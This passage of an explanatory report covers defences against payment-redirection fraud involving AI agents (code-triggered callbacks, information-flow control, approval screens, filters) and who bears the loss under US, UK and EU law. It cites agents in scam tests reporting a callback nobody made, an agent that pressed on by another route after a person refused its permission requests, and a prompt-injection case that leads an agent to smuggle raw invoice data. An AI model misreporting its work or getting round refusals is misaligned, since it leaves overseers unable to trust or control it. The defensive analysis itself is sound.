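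### Why a label can't verify a new account

If the furniture firm really has changed banks and emails its new account number, that number gets the same untrusted label as a criminal's would, and the policy blocks both. Somebody has to mark the new number as trusted before the city can pay the firm, but they can't tell from the label whether the number is genuine.

A criminal facing CaMeL or FIDES would therefore target the procedure for approving new account numbers. If a manager approves a number after only rereading the email, the labels provide little protection. The manager needs evidence from outside the email, usually from a callback to the supplier.

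### Where the callback belongs

Code should trigger the callback. When a person or an agent proposes a new account number, the accounting software can mark it as unverified and add a call to someone's task list. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action requires human approval. The same should apply to callbacks, because agents made only about 15% of the possible checks in scam tests by He and colleagues.

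A change to the supplier's phone number should also trigger a call to the old number. So should a new supplier record that resembles an existing one. Otherwise, an agent that can't edit the furniture firm's record might create a second one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, describes an agent that carried on with a different approach after one interviewee had refused several permission requests.

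The person who calls to verify a payment request should use the phone number that was on file before the request arrived, taken from a record the agent can't alter. The caller should also be able to see when that number last changed.

The person who calls the supplier then records the result in a field the agent can't write to, and the phone system adds the number dialled and the length of the call. Otherwise an agent could report a call that nobody made, as one did in the scam tests. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends denying agents write access to logs. Verification should apply only to the exact account number the supplier confirmed. If anyone later changes a digit, the software should block payment until somebody calls the supplier again.

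With these controls, even a fully deceived agent could cause only an unnecessary phone call, not a payment to the new account. The callback can still fail, for example if the phone number was already false, and it takes staff time.

### Could a voice agent make the call?

A voice agent, an AI system that talks on the phone, could make these calls more cheaply. Much of the callback's protection would remain if code chose the phone number and checked the answer. For example, the supplier could enter the new account number on the phone's keypad, and code could compare it with the number in the request. The voice agent itself couldn't mark the account as verified.

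Whoever answers could try to manipulate the voice agent with spoken instructions, so the system should treat the conversation as untrusted too. A clerk who knows the firm's bookkeeper might notice an odd answer that a voice agent would miss. Suppliers may be reluctant to give account details to an automated caller, with good reason, because criminals can use the same technology. A supplier that gets used to such calls may become easier to defraud.

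In the scam tests, agents could make simulated phone calls, and some became more confident in a false story after an accomplice confirmed it. This is indirect evidence for not letting the voice agent make the final judgement, but it doesn't show how well such an agent would handle a real conversation with a supplier.

### What an approver needs to see

Human approval works only if the approver can see what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and is allowed to send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approver can detect the problem only from the file's history.

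The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| Information on the screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
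| The same facts, organised to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the information seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the estimated effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Volunteers took twice as long with the best screen as with the simplest one and found it more demanding. The software behind the screen also has to detect the problem first, and in a separate test it missed about one violation in nine.

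Before approving a change of bank details, a manager needs to see the old and new account numbers, the email that supplied the new one, any pending payments, and the callback record. Without a callback, the manager can't tell from the other records whether the new account really belongs to the payee. The software should assemble this information from its own logs, because a deceived agent's summary may repeat the deception. The approval should cover only the exact change shown.

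### How closely people check

Approvers also stop looking closely when most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. For better evidence, Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 hired testers, replacing one of the requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

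Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected 45% of harmful requests even with the simplest screen, perhaps because half of the requests were harmful and each volunteer made only 12 decisions. A manager who sees one false bank change among hundreds of real ones is more like Anthropic's testers than these volunteers. But the testers had no money or code of their own at stake, so a manager might be more careful than they were.

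In the earlier expected-loss example, a company with no independent check lost an average of $86,100 a year. If a manager's approval were the only check and caught 13.6% of false changes, the company would still lose about $74,400 a year.

Two other studies found signs of the same fatigue among people who use AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and 31 involved approval requests that gave users too little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust, so software shouldn't relax its checks just because a manager has approved a hundred changes in a row.

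One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. A payables system could block payments to unverified accounts, allow small matched invoices to accounts it has paid for years, and send each new account to a manager. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may consider larger decisions more carefully, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

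### Training, filters, holds and alerts

Training helps recent models resist most standard prompt injections, but it helps much less when an email gives a false account number and contains no hidden instruction.

Filters look for malicious text before the agent acts on it. David C warns against relying on lists of suspicious phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* notes that a small filtering model may miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle that the main model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more but make every request slower and more expensive.

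Anthropic's auto mode combines a filter with an automated check on the agent's actions. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in this mode. Without these safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The attackers developed their attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how auto mode would perform against attackers who adapted to it.

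Holding the first payment to a new account and alerting a contact already on file works against both false claims and injections, but only if someone reads the alert and responds.

Logs can also reveal attacks. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their methods, so failed tool calls may be an early warning of an attack. An attempt to pay an unverified account should therefore alert a person, and the company should be able to pause the agent.

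### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI reportedly has the same doubt about AI browsers, and an ITPro headline listed in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes the problem as unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it.

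Researchers working on information-flow control sound more confident than David C. The CaMeL paper is titled *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and Costa and colleagues promise deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same rule always gives the same result. These claims are compatible with David C's doubt, which is about the model itself. CaMeL and FIDES accept that a model can be confused and enforce limits in the software around it. David C recommends this approach and cites the CaMeL paper as an early example.

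The harder disagreement is over how much of an agent's usefulness to give up for security. David C reports the privilege-lowering rule, and according to The Record, its creator acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Releasing payments to new accounts would hardly qualify, although some companies sell tools that let agents send money.

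Official advice and developers' evidence also differ on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve high-impact actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, far more than the human testers did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent needs less supervision, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

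More detailed guidance is still on the way. After several incidents involving AI models, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice in August 2026. It advised organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards and to make sure they can stop an agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. OWASP developed its list of agent risks with more than 100 specialists. Its principle of "least agency" means giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Wallsten and Oh Lam's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting views in March 2026, when it received over 80 substantive comments on securing agents.

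### Safeguards against false claims and prompt injection

The ratings below are judgements based on how each safeguard works and the evidence above. They apply only if the company has set up the safeguard correctly.

| Safeguard | Against a false claim | Against prompt injection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions | Strong against direct changes and payments, but people can still act on false advice | The same | Less automation |
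| Code that pays only verified accounts | Strong if the verification is sound | Strong if the agent can't change the verification | Delays to genuine bank changes |
| Information-flow control | Blocks an untrusted account number if a policy covers it, but can't tell whether the change is genuine | Strong within its policies | Fewer completed tasks and more set-up |
| Callback triggered by code | Strong if the call reaches the real supplier | Strong if the agent can't alter the number or result | Staff time |
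| Human approval without a callback | Weak | Moderate if the screen shows the full consequence | Time and fatigue |
| Model training | Limited | Good against standard attacks, less reliable against tailored ones | Little for the payer |
| Filters | Weak | Moderate, mainly against known attacks | False alarms, delay and computing costs |
| Payment holds and alerts | Moderate if someone responds | Moderate if someone responds | Late payments |

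## Who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong account?

If the city's $48,000 for the furniture firm ends up with a criminal, the city will probably bear the loss. American law gives it few claims against either bank, and its best argument may be that the furniture firm's carelessness enabled the fraud. British rules refund only the smallest businesses, and EU rules help a business mainly when a bank has failed to run the account-name check properly.

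### The payer's own bank

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that states enact, governs business payments by wire and ACH. New York's current version, published by the New York State Senate as *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), binds a customer to a payment order that the customer authorised or is bound by under the law of agency. It also binds the customer to an order that nobody authorised if the bank and customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both that procedure and any recorded instruction limiting the orders it could accept.

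Payment redirection fraud usually produces an authorised order. The criminal lied about who owned the account, but the city did tell its bank to pay that account number. Security procedures check that an order came from the customer, and this one did. The Washington State Legislature's *Security procedure* includes callbacks as a possible procedure, but the bank would call the city, whose staff would confirm the payment.

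Courts decide whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses another, and agrees in a record to be bound by payment orders sent under it, the law treats the chosen procedure as reasonable. A company that turns down a second approver so that its agent can pay invoices unattended may therefore be accepting the risk of loss.

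Under the 2022 amendments to the UCC, merely verifying an email address or phone number is not a security procedure, according to the Washington State Legislature. Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* reports that New York has enacted the amendments, effective 3 June 2026, joining 32 other states and the District of Columbia.

### The bank that receives the money

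The Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a federal appeals court ruling, concerns the bank that received the payments. Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018 it received emails in Olympic's name, sent from a lookalike domain, announcing a new account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. Nobody at Studco verified the change. Studco made four payments totalling $558,868.71 to the account, which belonged to Lesa Taylor, whom the scammers had deceived with a fake job. Nobody recovered the money, and Studco paid a second time, this time to Olympic.

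The credit union's software had flagged the mismatch between Olympic's name and Taylor's. But it produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, and no employee read the ones about this mismatch before Studco reported the fraud. The trial court held that reasonable routines would have exposed the problem and ordered the credit union to repay Studco.

The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision. Article 4A lets a receiving bank rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number identify different people, and the bank has no duty to check. The court held that only actual knowledge counts, so the unread warnings did not make the credit union liable. It reasoned that harmless mismatches are common, that reviewing them all would impede automated payments, and that Studco could have avoided the loss by not using an account number it wasn't sure of. On 6 October 2025, the Supreme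 Court declined to review the ruling, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He thought an investigation into Taylor's attempted overseas transfers might have given an employee actual knowledge before Studco's last two payments, which totaled more than $150,000. But in his view Studco could claim only from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which could then claim from 1st Advantage.

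A claim against the payer's own bank has limits too. Under the New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (2026), a business doesn't have to cover a payment order if the name and number conflicted and the person paid wasn't entitled to the money. It loses this protection if its bank proves the business had notice that banks might pay by number alone. A statement signed by the business is enough proof, so banks have a reason to put one in their account agreements. The payer can still sue the account holder, but the money may already be gone.

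Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules, fully in force since June 2026, apply to receiving banks as well as payers, according to ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect*. The rules do not change who is liable for fraud under federal law, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*.

The rules could still affect lawsuits indirectly. If a bank employee reads a mismatch warning before the bank credits the account, the bank may have the actual knowledge that was missing in Studco's case. Closer monitoring might therefore expose a bank to more claims.

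### Whether the buyer must pay twice

The furniture firm still hasn't received its $48,000 and will want the city to pay again. The Sixth Circuit considered a similar dispute between two car dealers in *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018). Don Hinds had agreed to buy twenty Ford Explorers from Beau Townsend for about $736,000. A hacker controlled the mailbox of Beau Townsend's sales manager and had set it to divert emails from Don Hinds. When Don Hinds offered to pay by cheque, the hacker replied from the manager's real address and asked for a wire transfer to an account in Texas. Don Hinds sent the money and collected the cars.

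The trial court ordered Don Hinds to pay again because Beau Townsend had received nothing. The Sixth Circuit found that reasoning too simple. It said the loss should fall on the party in the best position to prevent the fraud, and it sent the case back for a trial on how far each side was responsible. We therefore can't tell from the opinion who finally bore the loss. The court also chose not to publish the opinion as a full precedent, which limits its authority.

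The court gave two legal grounds for this test. Under contract law, a court may assign the risk of a shared mistake where that is reasonable, and both dealers were mistaken about how they had agreed to pay. Under agency law, a business whose carelessness lets an impostor appear to act for it may be liable for the impostor's actions. The court based the second ground on a 1945 Ohio case about a teenager who posed as a car park attendant and crashed a customer's car, though it acknowledged that later Ohio decisions had not applied the doctrine consistently.

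The Sixth Circuit also discussed two earlier cases. In one, a truck buyer bore a $570,000 loss because it should have confirmed new bank details that contradicted all the previous ones. In the other, defendants who had sent a $63,000 settlement to a fraudster didn't have to pay again, because the claimant's lawyer had learned two days earlier that someone was trying to divert the money and hadn't warned them. The law firm Reminger sees a later Ohio decision as a strong signal that the state's courts may adopt the same test.

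This test gives both sides a reason to be careful. The furniture firm would blame the city for not calling, while the city would point to the firm's hijacked mailbox. A callback could prevent the dispute. Another dealer, Bill Estes Ford, received false payment instructions for a purchase of about $220,000 it was making from Beau Townsend. It became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend, whose manager said he had not sent them.

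An agent could weaken the city's position if it logs a warning about the new account and the city pays anyway, because the firm then has written evidence that the city could have prevented the loss.

### Refunds in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) covers individuals, microenterprises and charities. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Charities qualify if their annual income is below £1 million, according to ClearScore's *APP scam reimbursement*.

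The sending bank must normally refund the victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct up to £100. It can recover half the refund from the receiving bank. The rules cover payments between UK accounts through Faster Payments and CHAPS. A furniture shop with eight staff that lost £40,000 to a false invoice could expect at least £39,900 back. A firm with fifty staff would have no right to a refund under these rules.

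A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, which requires a "significant degree of carelessness". One example is ignoring the bank's specific warning that a payment is probably a scam. If a small firm lets an agent release payments, the agent may receive that warning, and the bank could argue that the firm is responsible if the agent ignores it.

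The rules also describe a customer "deceived into granting" authorisation. If an agent released the payment, a bank might object that no person was deceived. The firm could reply that the agent acted on the firm's authority, so deceiving the agent amounted to deceiving the firm. The firm's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because the theft and the loss are the same whether a person or an agent was deceived.

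Larger businesses are unlikely to gain protection soon. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, but it does not list extending the rules to them.

### When an EU bank's name check fails

Under EU law, much as under American law, liability depends first on the account number. Article 88 of the second Payment Services Directive, reproduced on the legal website Lewik, treats a payment as correctly executed if the bank sent it to the account number it was given. The bank is not liable if the customer supplied the wrong number, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

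The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), which is in force, makes an exception when the payer's bank fails to provide the account-name check as required and the payment goes to the wrong account as a result. In that case, Article 5c requires the bank to refund the payer. If the bank warns of a mismatch and the payer continues anyway, the payer generally bears the loss. A company whose agent dismisses the warning would probably bear the loss too, because the bank provided the required check.

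Banks must offer the check for ordinary credit transfers as well as instant ones, according to a briefing co-written by Julia Siebrecht. A business that has opted out can hardly claim a refund on the grounds that its bank didn't run the check, but it can opt back in.

A broader reform is under way but does not yet apply. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026) sets out the agreed text. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on 5 May 2026. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) says that the reform's provisions on name checks and the related liability apply 27 months after entry into force, which means the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

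### When software sent the order

None of the judgments above involved an AI agent, so what follows is an argument from the wording of the statutes, not settled law. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

Under American agency law, only a person can generally be an agent, and a program is treated as a tool of whoever uses it. If the city gives its software permission to release payments, the city has probably authorised any payment order the software sends within that permission. A lie about the account number doesn't change this, just as it wouldn't if a clerk had believed the lie.

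The loss is harder to assign when the agent exceeds its permission. Suppose the city has told its agent never to pay more than $25,000, and a prompt injection makes it send $48,000. The city could say it never authorised the order, but the order may bind the city anyway if the agent used its real login and the bank followed a commercially reasonable procedure. Where the city sets the limit is therefore crucial, because a bank generally has to follow a limit the city has given it in a record, but can't be expected to know about one that exists only in the agent's instructions.

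The New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* gives customers another defence. A customer doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorised order that passed the security procedure if it proves that certain people didn't cause the order. These include anyone it had entrusted with payment duties and anyone who gained access to its systems for sending payment orders, whether or not the customer was at fault. The city could argue that the criminal only sent an email and never had access to its systems. The bank would answer that the criminal used the city's payment system through its agent. The bank's argument seems stronger, because the exception is meant for breaches that didn't come from the customer's side.

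If the city isn't liable for the payment, the bank must refund it, and the two can't agree otherwise in advance, according to Public.Law's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* (2018).

When a company sends a payment order to its bank through an outside communication system, that system counts as the company's agent under the rule in Public.Law's *Transmission of Payment Order Through Funds-Transfer or Other Communication System* (2014). If the system changes the order, the changed version prevails. A company could be bound by a criminal's account number if its outside payables platform substituted that number for the right one. But the rule concerns systems that transmit orders, and a court might not apply it to software that also decides whom to pay.

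### The agent supplier's contract

The city could also try to recover the money from the business that sold it the agent. Terms vary, but business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accurate results, exclude indirect losses and cap the seller's liability at the fees paid over some period. If the city paid $500 a month for the agent and the cap was a year's fees, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $48,000 it lost.

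If a manager approved the agent's draft, the seller can also argue that the approval caused the loss. A buyer with bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on the seller's liability for payments that break the buyer's written limits, and for access to the logs it would need to prove what happened.

Regulation may give some agent suppliers duties of their own. Nacha's monitoring rules extend to service providers that help a business authorise or transmit ACH payments, which could include some of these suppliers. In November 2026 the FCA updated its guidance on AI agents that may be offering regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026). Neither the rules nor the guidance necessarily gives a defrauded customer a right to compensation.

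### Insurance for a deceived agent

Crime insurance can cover payment redirection fraud, depending on the policy's wording. In 2015 American Tooling Center wired $834,000 to a fraudster who posed as a Chinese supplier and blamed the change of account on an audit, according to *Sixth Circuit Finds Insurer Obligated to Cover Loss from Fraudulent Email Scheme*. Its insurer, Travelers, refused to pay. Justia's *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co* (2018) reports that the Sixth Circuit ruled against Travelers because computer fraud had directly caused the loss and no exclusion applied. American Tooling had paid the real supplier about half the debt, with the rest contingent on the insurance claim. But in 2016 the Fifth Circuit had denied coverage to the oil company Apache for a similar fraud, so American courts have treated such clauses differently.

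Many insurers now sell separate cover for "social engineering" fraud, often with a lower limit. Some policies require the company to verify a change of bank details before it pays, for instance by a callback. If an agent skips a required callback, the company could lose its cover as well as the payment. If the agent falsely records that it made the call, the company could also end up making an untrue statement to its insurer. A record from the phone system would help show whether the call took place.

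Policies may also describe the victim of the deception as an employee. If no employee read the email, an insurer could argue that this cover doesn't apply. The company might do better under a computer-fraud clause like American Tooling's, but an insurer could reply that the company's own software made the payment with the company's permission. A company that lets an agent release payments would be wise to get written confirmation from its insurer that the policy covers losses when software is deceived, and to find out what the insurer accepts as a callback.
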